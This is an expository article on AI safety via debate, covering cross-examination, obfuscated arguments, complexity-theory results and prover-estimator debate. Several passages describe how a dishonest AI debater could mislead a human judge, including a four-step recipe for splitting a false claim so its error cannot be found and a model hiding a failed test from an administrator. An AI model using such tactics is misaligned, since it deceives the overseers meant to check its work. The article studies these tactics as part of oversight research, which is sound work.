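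The copy could also refuse to choose, or call the question badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hope the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion. A debater who wouldn't commit to a claim under questioning should find it hard to rely on that claim later. Barnes and colleagues admit that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

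The rules let a debater ask the opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. This helps catch a debater who is only sometimes inconsistent. If each answer has a 20% chance of contradicting what the debater says later, the chance of at least one contradiction in ten independent answers is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But the rule can also hurt an honest debater who sometimes makes mistakes. With a 5% chance of a slip per answer, the opponent finds at least one slip about 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would make it easier to tell an occasional slip from frequent inconsistency.

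### Stand-ins for saved copies

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team needed substitutes, one of which was backtracking. If a debater's answer surprised the questioner, the two went back to the round in which the disputed statement first appeared. The debater confirmed the answer, and the questioner could choose different moves knowing it. Once a debate finished without backtracking, both sides had correctly predicted every answer they used, which has much the same effect as committing to the answers in advance. But the method depends on good faith, because someone about to lose could keep going back.

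The other substitute used teams of two. Suppose Alice thinks Bob has changed his meaning to suit the debate. Bob's partner, who has been out of the room, reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the question. Alice's partner then sees the whole debate and both answers, and Alice's team wins if he or she correctly guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. The researchers had not yet tried this when they published the idea. Commenters pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a side that expects to lose should always challenge. Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler version, in which the partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers in the debater's place. This encourages debaters to leave their partners clear notes on what they mean.

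One commenter proposed that Alice ask yes/no questions and win outright if Bob and his partner disagree. Two weaknesses came up in the discussion. Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people would answer differently, and Bob and his partner could agree to say "yes" to everything, which would make them perfectly consistent. Asking one of them whether X is true and the other whether X is false might fix the second weakness. The same precaution would make sense whenever someone asks copies of a model yes/no questions.

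Cross-examination may also cause problems in training. It rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and the opponent may be a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates lose unless they choose the same move and have no secret way to coordinate. Anything that helps a player predict a teammate also helps the other team. They think the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would keep, so models trained on it might behave strangely or never settle on a strategy.

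### Confidence and claims that depend on each other

By the end of 2020 debaters could also attach probabilities to claims, which required a different way of scoring. Suppose an honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the forecast closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, because the claim turns out true that often.

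Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best average score when she states the probability she believes. One such rule scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. In the example, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points when it is false. Over 100 such claims, it gains about 2 points in total on the true ones and loses about 10.6 on the false ones.

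Another problem arose when claims depended on each other. A dishonest debater might offer two claims, A and B, that together imply a wrong answer. The honest debater knows from other evidence that they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If she gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under the new rules, when one debater posed several questions, both sides answered each one assuming that this debater's own answers to the earlier ones were correct. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance, and B a 0% chance if A is true, which correctly implies that they can't both be true. Debaters can express this dependence only because they may state probabilities, which the administrator's yes/no answers didn't allow.

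### Debaters without limits: from PSPACE to NEXP

The theory of debate models the judge as a fast computer program and studies which problems the debaters could help it solve. Irving and colleagues showed that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve, in any amount of time, with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question (as n² does and 2^n doesn't). Debate can't cover problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by trying every possible continuation one after another, which takes only about as much memory as one transcript.

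According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems for which every correct "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE and, most experts believe, much more.

The gain comes from the same trick as in the iceberg debate. Suppose a computation passes through a huge number of states, each too large for the judge to read, and the dishonest debater lies about the last one. In recursive debate, this debater describes the state at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains an error. But because the states are so large, the judge can only read a vague description of them. After two moves, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Very many readings of the middle may fit some reading of the beginning, and very many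 others some reading of the end, even if none fits both, so the honest debater can't tell which half to attack.

Now suppose the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at the start. The copy has a most likely answer for every digit of every state, so it has in effect committed to a complete record without writing it down. The honest debater searches this record for a step that doesn't follow from the one before and steers the debate towards it. The judge then reads only the few digits involved in that step. If the dishonest debater changes one of them to hide the error, the honest debater asks the saved copy for the same digit and shows the judge the contradiction.

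This requires an honest debater who can search an exponentially long record and predict what the opponent's copy will answer. The argument assumes that the debaters know the same things because they are copies of each other, but copies that have worked on opposite sides may no longer have the same knowledge.

### One disputed step in a complete transcript

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a result for debaters with realistic limits. They consider polynomial-time computations, in which the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the size of the question and some steps require a human judgement. In their version of cross-examination, the debaters and the verifier can question independent copies of the debaters that don't communicate, and the verifier may read selected parts of a transcript. They note that querying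 such a copy of a language model can be as simple as removing the earlier messages of the debate from its input.

In this protocol, the first debater writes out every step of the computation, the second names one step that they claim is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, consulting a person if it requires human judgement. If the transcript is correct, any step the second debater names will pass. If its final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the entries it relies on, so an honest second debater can run the computation, find that step and win.

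For a computation with T steps and human questions of length l, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T and the verifier needs time proportional to l log T. The number of human answers stays constant as T grows. With a million steps, a step's location takes about twenty binary digits to write down, and a person judges at most one step. In the corresponding protocol without cross-examination, the verifier has to read whole intermediate states, so the amount of reading grows with the memory the computation uses.

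Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider tasks such as drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and a person would have to judge every passage. During training, one model could instead set out its reasoning on each passage, a second could flag one passage as wrong, and a person would read only that one. When people later use the model, they judge no passages themselves and trust the answer unless the second model objects.

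The proof assumes that people answer every question correctly and that the models can predict those answers. It also assumes that a person could, with enough time, check the whole transcript. In the basic theorem, both debaters follow the same instructions, so the first debater can't choose how to split the problem. A further theorem lets the model write its own solution and justification, but the procedure for checking them is fixed and must be short enough for the honest debaters to carry out. Neither theorem covers a model that can split a claim however it likes and leave the opponent to find the error.

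### Tests on language models

Researchers have tried questioning language models for consistency, though mostly outside debate. In an early experiment, *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questioned another over several turns about a factual claim, looking for contradictions. This substantially improved the detection of factual errors. But the method relied on prompts alone, so the model under questioning, unlike a trained debater, had not been trained with rewards for getting past the examiner.

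*Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a program that tests whether a model's explanation fits its other answers. The model first answers a multiple-choice question and explains its choice. The program breaks the question and the explanation into short subject-predicate-object statements, looks for patterns in them, and writes yes/no follow-up questions. It then checks whether the model's replies match the answers that would be consistent with the explanation. For example, if a model explained that a metal spoon gets hot because metal conducts heat, the program might ask whether metal conducts heat, and the consistent answer would be "yes".

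Both methods look for contradictions, as cross-examination does, but neither has a debater arguing for the opposite answer. They also miss errors that a model repeats consistently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debates between a proposer and a critic with a single model arguing alone, shortened versions of both, and a judge model answering without help, but no debater in these set-ups cross-examined a saved copy of its opponent. No one seems to have tested the full procedure with trained debaters, saved copies and human judges yet, so the case for it rests on OpenAI's reports and the proofs.

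### Omissions, fine splits and implicit premises

If the system administrator had a second model arguing against the update, cross-examination could help her discover omissions. Suppose the first model shows her thirty-nine passed tests and leaves out the one that failed. The opponent can ask a saved copy of the first model whether any test failed. If the copy answers "yes", the opponent can quote the missing fact in the first model's own words. If it answers "no", its false answer is on record, but the administrator will recognise it as false only if the opponent can produce the test log or get a contradictory answer. Repeated questioning won't produce a contradiction if the model gives the same false answer every time.

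The opponent can expose an implicit premise in the same way, by asking whether the tests run the code that changed. If the model admits that they don't, a verifier may be less likely to overlook the gap than if nobody had mentioned it.

Cross-examination helps much less when a debater misleads by choosing how finely to split a claim. If the update depends on twenty likely steps, a copy can truthfully and consistently say that each will probably work. The opponent would have to ask how likely it is that all twenty will work.

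A debater can also answer every question accurately and still slant what the judge learns about a side issue. Holland and colleagues try to limit this by having the cross-examiner check for persistent deviations across rounds.

All of this depends on the questioner knowing what to ask about. In the debate about primes, the honest debater could see that the argument depended on the word "between". In a long argument there may be no such clue. Barnes and Christiano found that even with all these rules in place, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Questioning a saved copy doesn't reveal such an error, because the copy can't locate the error either.

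## Obfuscated arguments: splitting a false claim so that the error cannot be found

Barnes and Christiano call such an argument "obfuscated". Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. There are only a few wrong steps, and the argument is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find them. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Shah and colleagues note that she therefore has to guess which sub-claim to attack.

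Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate may take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano observed that obfuscated arguments were hard to distinguish from honest ones in debates between people.

### What the judge sees

Rejecting every long argument in which the opponent suspects a hidden error could protect a judge from obfuscated arguments, but it would also let a dishonest opponent defeat some true conclusions. Some true conclusions need long arguments that a single wrong step would ruin, and the opponent can claim that such an argument contains an error he can't locate.

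The judge reads a complicated argument that may be honest or obfuscated. In either case, one debater says that errors are unlikely enough to trust it, and the other says that it probably contains an error somewhere. The steps the judge checks are all correct if the argument is honest, and almost all correct if it is obfuscated.

The honest debater would win if she could convince the judge that her opponent would have found any error that existed. Barnes and Christiano therefore restrict the problem to cases where she can't do this. Her opponent may have been unable to find an error, or she may not know whether he could. She may also know that he could, but only from long experience that she can't turn into an argument.

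A dishonest debater can do damage by forcing a draw, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way to do this. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because nobody can use a procedure that always ends in a draw.

### Factoring RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes, to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding the two primes is extremely hard. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

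The honest debater says it does. She runs a test that detects numbers that aren't prime, reports the result and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

He chooses X so that both claims seem equally likely to be true. The example is simplest if both claims cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. Exactly one of RSA-2048's two prime factors is in that range, so exactly one claim is false.

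The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, because her test shows that RSA-2048 has factors. If she could reliably tell which one, she could factor RSA-2048 by attacking the false half each time he split the claim, until only one prime factor was left after about 1,024 halvings. The judge could check a single leaf, such as "this particular number does not divide RSA-2048", by doing the division. But the number of leaves has 309 digits, and only one leaf is false.

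*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the dishonest debater splits the range into many intervals at once, instead of two, and claims that none contains a factor. This takes him almost no effort, while his opponent has to search every interval.

He can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying that it contains an error he can't locate. In this example the judge has good reason not to believe him. The proof is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring the number, so his failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. They worry about arguments that are harder to tell apart, and note that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

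### One false leaf in 1,024

In formal logic, a debater can split a false claim so that exactly one leaf is false at every level of splitting. The method uses statements of the form P ⇒ Q ("if P, then Q"), which are false only when P is true and Q is false.

To argue for a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Together, these claims imply F, so exactly one of them must be false. If A is true, the false one is A ⇒ F; otherwise, it is A. For example, F could be "the update is safe" and A could be "this covered coin shows heads". Nobody knows which claim is false until someone uncovers the coin.

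He then splits each claim again. To defend a claim X, he picks a new statement B with a 50% chance of being true and claims B ⇒ X and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X, which together imply X. Both claims are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The table shows the result after two levels, where he uses B to split A and another such statement, C, to split A ⇒ F.

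| A | Next statement | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four leaves has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

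She learns very little from finding no error in those 50 leaves. Suppose she initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one false leaf. Finding 50 correct leaves raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only about 51%. To reach 95%, she would have to check about 970 leaves and find them all correct. Checking every leaf may not work either, since a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true statements would reject about ten leaves of a sound argument.

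Scoring the debaters on their probabilities, as the OpenAI team did by late 2020, favours the honest side on average, but only slightly per leaf. Suppose the honest debater gives each leaf a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false and her opponent says 1 in 100,000. Under the logarithmic rule, he outscores her by about 1 point in total on the 1,023 true leaves and scores about 4.6 points less than her on the false one. The judge would need to check thousands of leaves, and almost never make a mistake, before the opponent's overconfidence reliably left him with the lower score.

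This construction hides a false statement, but it doesn't make the question easier to judge. Half of the leaves still contain F, and the judge can't settle some of those without knowing whether F is true. A debater who wants to persuade a person needs sub-claims that sound relevant and that she can assess. Barnes and Christiano describe roughly how to find them:

1. Pick a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
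2. Make sure that it would really support your answer if it were true, and that an honest debater might plausibly use it.
3. Argue that it is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend those arguments in the same way.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many relevant false assumptions that make a false answer easy to defend. Cross-examination doesn't help because the debater never needs to know which sub-claims are false.

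### The physics trees

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each example is a tree of sub-questions. Every sub-question has an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the sub-questions below it should together imply its own dishonest answer. In one tree, two answers of "yes" should imply that something speeds up.

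A flaw could be a dishonest answer that is obviously worse than the honest one, or a step that doesn't follow from the answers below it. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except checking every point, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. A commenter noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread her doubt evenly over the parts, as anyone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

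Honest arguments were long as well. An honest tree had around 30 points with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides hardly disagreed at the leaves. In the largest disagreement, one side gave a probability of about 100% and the other gave 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

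Such small disagreements matter in a long argument. If 30 independent steps are each 96% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only 29%. A judge who can't tell 96% from 100% on a single step therefore can't tell a strong argument from one that probably fails.

Honest debaters can also choose a bad split by accident. One honest debater's tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 points but had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had received one particular point, because the debater hadn't thought carefully about which Wikipedia quotes could support it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the tree around all the forces on the iceberg.

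### What debaters with limited computing power can prove

The proofs that extended debate to PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected real models to have. They hoped that models would have clever ways of representing a problem that let them find the important parts of an argument too long to write out. A person would check those parts, and the debaters' skill would justify trusting the rest. Barnes and Christiano now call this hope "overly optimistic", because the clever representations may not help a debater find an error in an obfuscated argument.

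*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyzes how much work a two-level debate takes. As a made-up example, suppose a model's argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. If the opponent knows which step is wrong, the debaters write out the 1,000 steps and then explain only that one, for a total of 2,000. If neither debater knows, the opponent has to go through all one million steps, and recursive debate saves no work.

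Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that could be verified with that same computing power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, this limits debate to a class of problems called MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin can be arbitrarily clever and gives Arthur a single proof. Arthur has only polynomial time to check it but may toss coins, for example to decide which parts to read. A yes/no problem is in MA if Arthur has a method of checking with two properties:

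- When the correct answer is "yes", Merlin has a proof that Arthur accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
- When the correct answer is "no", Arthur accepts any proof with a probability of at most 1/3.

Arthur can make errors as rare as he likes by repeating the check with new coin tosses. MA lies within PSPACE, and most experts believe MA is much smaller.

In practice, an argument can be trusted if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single error, or if its conclusion is wrong only when many steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion based on 1,024 steps can be false only if at least 10% of the steps are false. Checking 50 steps at random will then expose a false conclusion more than 99% of the time. If one false step were enough to make the conclusion false, and only one step was false, the same checks would find it about 5% of the time. Later protocols, including those of Brown-Cohen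 and colleagues and those in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), restrict how a debater may split a claim, to exclude such fragile arguments.

Debate might still let people verify arguments that they couldn't follow alone, but the arguments would have to be small relative to the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. Experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can check step by step. Their concepts make the reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts from experience rather than proof. A model that has learnt useful shortcuts from its training data would be in the same position.

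### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, Christiano's other proposal for supervising models on tasks too hard for people, also splits questions into parts. As Barnes explained to Filan, a model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a harder question and gives parts of it to the model. A new model learns to imitate the two of them working together, and the process repeats. Each new model imitates a larger tree of questions and answers.

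In a reply to a commenter, Barnes wrote that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument here is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. The final answer may then be wrong, and people can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without expanding all of it.

For example, suppose someone asks whether RSA-2048 is prime, and the tree splits the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into 1,024 intervals. The model can't identify which interval contains the factor, so its best guess for each may be "no factor here". Those guesses would be correct for 1,023 intervals, but combining them would give the false conclusion that the number is prime. Asking for a primality test would have given the correct answer.

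This can happen without anyone being dishonest. But iterated amplification has no debater who gains by looking for a bad split, so bad splits might be rarer than in debate. Barnes and Christiano say only that the problem "might be an important quantitative limitation" for both methods.

### Could the judge learn to recognise these arguments?

An obfuscated argument might look suspicious to an expert, so one commenter suggested letting the honest debater claim that her opponent had deliberately split the problem to hide the error. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but the honest debater still has to justify her suspicion to the judge. If her only reason is that she has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy, the judge has no way to check it.

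In an example Barnes gave Filan, one debater knows from experience that solving a certain problem by conservation of energy is more likely to work than adding up all the forces, and the opponent claims the opposite experience. In principle, a model could split its claim into how well each approach worked on the first half of its training examples and on the second half, and the opponent could challenge either figure. But a model doesn't keep such records, so neither debater could tell which figure was wrong. Barnes said she might notice a fishy argument in mechanics, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable one looked like.

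Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs of an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments can have both. The first is that the argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. The second is that it is long, with many steps that must all hold. An expert who reached an answer by intuition has to justify that intuition to a layperson or build a longer argument that avoids it.

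Barnes hoped another method, imitative generalisation, might help with knowledge that comes from experience. It would turn what a model has learnt from data into something people can inspect, such as a very long text of rules and facts, and people would judge how plausible those rules are. She told Filan that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work in practice.

Another idea is to test whether a debater can answer the kind of question the argument depends on. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with factoring. The opponent secretly multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater whether the product has a prime factor in a certain interval. If the copy wrongly says "no", the opponent can reveal the factor. A commenter objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the debater only if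 the test question and the original question were similarly difficult, and nobody knew how to define similar difficulty usefully. For some problems, the opponent can't prepare a suitable test question with a known answer.

### Writing out the whole argument first

Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand before the debate begins. The honest debater could then quote a contradiction in her opponent's argument, or quote an unsupported statement and ask him to point to the sentences that support it.

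Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how she imagined running debates in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, so it can't solve problems beyond the complexity class MA. Barnes and Christiano point out that a complicated debate isn't needed if there is enough computing power to check every step. Both sides can write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate human judgement can look for errors.

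For the system administrator, writing everything out might be practical for a small update. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that for a large one, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### A handful of physics questions

The evidence that people can build these arguments comes from a few physics questions and the judgement of the researchers who studied them. A commenter asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the errors. Barnes replied "Not systematically" and said she would be excited to see such experiments. She told Filan that the team had written some arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people shouldn't necessarily be convinced.

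Without that test, some of the errors may have been easier to find than the team thought. A fresh expert might have spotted one in minutes, which would make the argument confusing but not obfuscated. The results might also understate the problem. Barnes noted that people may not be naturally good at building such arguments and that models might be better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from the problem having "emerged naturally" in debates between people that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. That seems plausible, but a few examples can't show how often it would happen in training.

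A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* doubted that obfuscation works for most subjects. The dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many final subclaims, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard. For instance, someone who lies about the meaning of a text in an unfamiliar language might soon contradict himself.

The reply distinguished weak obfuscation from the kind in the factoring example. Weak cases are common, because a debater asked to find the best of something often knows that more work might turn up a better answer. In most such cases, the opponent can win with more computing time. Factoring is different because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is very wide, so moderately more time doesn't help. If the administrator's second model could find the faulty step in the update with ten times as much computing time, she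 could solve the problem by paying for that time.

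## Proofs about which decompositions can be checked with few human answers

If neither debater can find the error in an obfuscated argument, a debate needs rules that either keep such arguments out or let the honest side win without finding the error. Theorists have proved that several sets of rules do this, each for a limited class of arguments. They count both the human answers needed and the honest debater's computation, because a refutation is useless if it takes too long to compute. In each set of rules below, Alice makes a claim and Bob disputes it.

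### Fixing the computation in advance

A debater who can't choose how to split a claim can't choose a misleading split. In their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give both debaters the same instructions, which fix every step of a computation, including the questions to put to people. Alice claims that the instructions lead to "yes". If the debaters can question copies of each other, she writes out every step and Bob points to a wrong one. Without copies, they halve the dispute again and again:

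1. Alice writes down the state of the computation at its halfway point, meaning everything it holds in memory at that moment.
2. Bob says whether her error lies in the first half or the second.
3. They do the same with the half he picked, until a single step is left.
4. The verifier checks that step and asks a person if it calls for human judgement.

Suppose the instructions say to add eight payments to an empty account, and Alice claims a final balance of £90 when the correct balance is £80. Bob adds the payments himself and gets £40 after the first four. If Alice also gives £40 as the halfway balance, her error is in the second half. If she gives any other figure, there is an error in the first half. Bob can always tell which half to challenge, because the halfway balance has one correct value and he can compute it. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater prevented this by choosing a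 split whose false half neither side could identify.

The honest debater's work and the number of human answers grow no faster than in the version with copies. But the verifier now has to read the whole state at every halving, so her work grows in proportion to S log T, where T is the number of steps and S is the memory used. A million steps take about twenty halvings, so if the computation keeps a 500-page document in memory, she reads about 10,000 pages.

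### When people's answers vary

Two people may answer the same question differently, and so may one person on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have a second version, in which each question has some probability of getting a "yes". It does use copies of the debaters, and it works like this:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next entry in the record is "yes", given the earlier entries it depends on.
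2. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. They add the two and keep the fractional part, so neither side can steer the result. This number settles the entry, with the probability that Alice stated.
3. Bob may stop the debate at any step and object to her probability.
4. If he objects, the verifier puts that question to people many times. Alice loses if the share of "yes" answers is too far from her figure, and otherwise she wins. If Bob never objects, the last entry decides.

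For example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and writes a plan for a literature review that excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one study out and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would see such a flaw in it. Bob objects, so the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see such a flaw.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose an update is safe only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out "yes", and each is practically certain to do so. If each probability is 0.001 lower, the chance that they all come out "yes" falls to 37% (0.999^1000). The theorem measures this magnification by a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than Kδ. In this example K is about 1,000. If the update needed only a majority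 of the 1,000, and each judgement were 90% likely to come out "yes", the probabilities would all have to fall by nearly 0.4 before the result was in doubt, so a K of 2.5 would be enough.

The number of human answers grows with K², so the method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring that rate as close to 100% as needed.

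With the constants printed in the protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question, because the verifier has to measure a probability to within 1/600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified a slightly different version, with other constants, in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The theorem shows that the number of human answers need not grow with the length of the computation, but it doesn't establish how many a real debate would need.

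### The price of writing everything out

Both versions that use copies require Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be infeasible, because a model may have learnt a shortcut that solves a problem in a few steps, while the version that people could follow might be as long as all the text the model was trained on. Recursive debate was meant to avoid writing out the long version, but it again lets the debaters choose how to split the argument.

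Later work has also reduced how much of a debate the verifier has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this in bits. Suppose Alice writes out the value of every gate in a circuit (a computation built from elementary logical operations), and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads only that gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs, which is about 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates.

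More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the verifier reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. She can't do much better than that when the answer depends on every bit of the input, because she must then be able to reach all of them. If she reads 10 bits, choosing each one based on those before it, there are fewer than 2^10 positions she could ever read. Being able to reach every bit of a million-bit input requires reading about 20. The paper gives "around 20" as the practical figure for an input of that size, although its theorem allows a constant multiple of it.

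This theorem does little to address obfuscated arguments, because the difficulty there is the honest debater's search for the error, not the judge's reading, and the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how much the verifier must read when debaters have limited computing power or when the computation includes questions to people.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a protocol without Bob. The model first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its complete list of questions and predicted human answers, so that it can't change an answer later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that running the computation on those answers produces the claimed result. The verifier picks entries from the list at random and asks people whether the predicted answers are right.

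This works only if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A false result then requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be wrong, so a number of checks proportional to 1/ε will probably find one. Without such an assumption, no single-model method can work for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which uses computations whose result depends on every answer being correct.

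Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but it doesn't make an argument robust if every step must hold. Suppose an update depends on twenty steps and the model lists five people's answers to each. The model can pass off a bad update with three false entries out of a hundred, all about the same step. Checking one entry at random would find a false one 3% of the time. With one answer per step, a random check would find the false one 5% of the time.

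### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which lets Alice choose the split but no longer expects Bob to find her error. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. When a round begins, Bob has already stated a probability for the disputed claim. The round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
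2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. This lets him say that one of them is false without saying which.
4. The organisers draw one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and apply the aggregation rule to it. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. The bigger the gap, the more points change hands.
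5. Alice picks the sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person's answer replaces the random draw.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten sub-claims that must all be true, but one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and puts the chance that all ten are true at zero. Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and a person checks it. She gains 0.1 points if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. In recursive debate, Bob would have had to name the false sub-claim, and he would have been wrong nine times in ten.

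An honest Alice can win because a dishonest Bob eventually contradicts either himself or the human verifier. Suppose Alice claims that an update can restore backups and offers three trials as evidence, at least two of which must have worked for the claim to hold. All three worked, but Bob dishonestly gives her claim a 30% chance. To be consistent with that figure, he must give at least one trial a chance of about 53% or less. Alice says that this trial's probability is too low, and the human verifier confirms that the trial worked. If Bob instead admits that all three trials worked, he contradicts his 30% figure, and Alice gains from the contradiction.

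The protocol also gives Alice a starting reward that depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. It raises the stakes each round so that a late gain outweighs earlier losses. With stakes suited to this example, Bob loses about 0.60 points on average whichever way he lies, compared with 0.44 if he is honest from the start.

### Stability

In that example, Bob can't deny the conclusion without being badly wrong about at least one trial. But if the conclusion required all of 100 sub-claims to be true, he could give it a probability of zero and still give each sub-claim 99%. Whichever sub-claim Alice picked, she would gain only about 0.01.

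The theorem therefore requires an honest Alice to use a stable split. A split is ρ-stable if randomly altering the correct answers to its sub-claims, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are coordinated. The two-out-of-three rule is stable with ρ = 1.5 when all three trials worked. When 100 sub-claims are all true, a rule that requires every one of them is stable only with ρ = 100.

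An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three co-authors found the mistake, and the revised version of July 2026 instead uses the overall probability that each answer is wrong.

If Alice can answer all her own sub-claims correctly and her splits are stable, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points from a debate of depth d, whatever Bob does. If she is sometimes dishonest, some strategy for Bob limits her average score to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by answering correctly. The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even if her splits are unstable. The drawback is that a true argument also fails if its only available splits are unstable.

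Bob's work also grows roughly as 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into very few parts.

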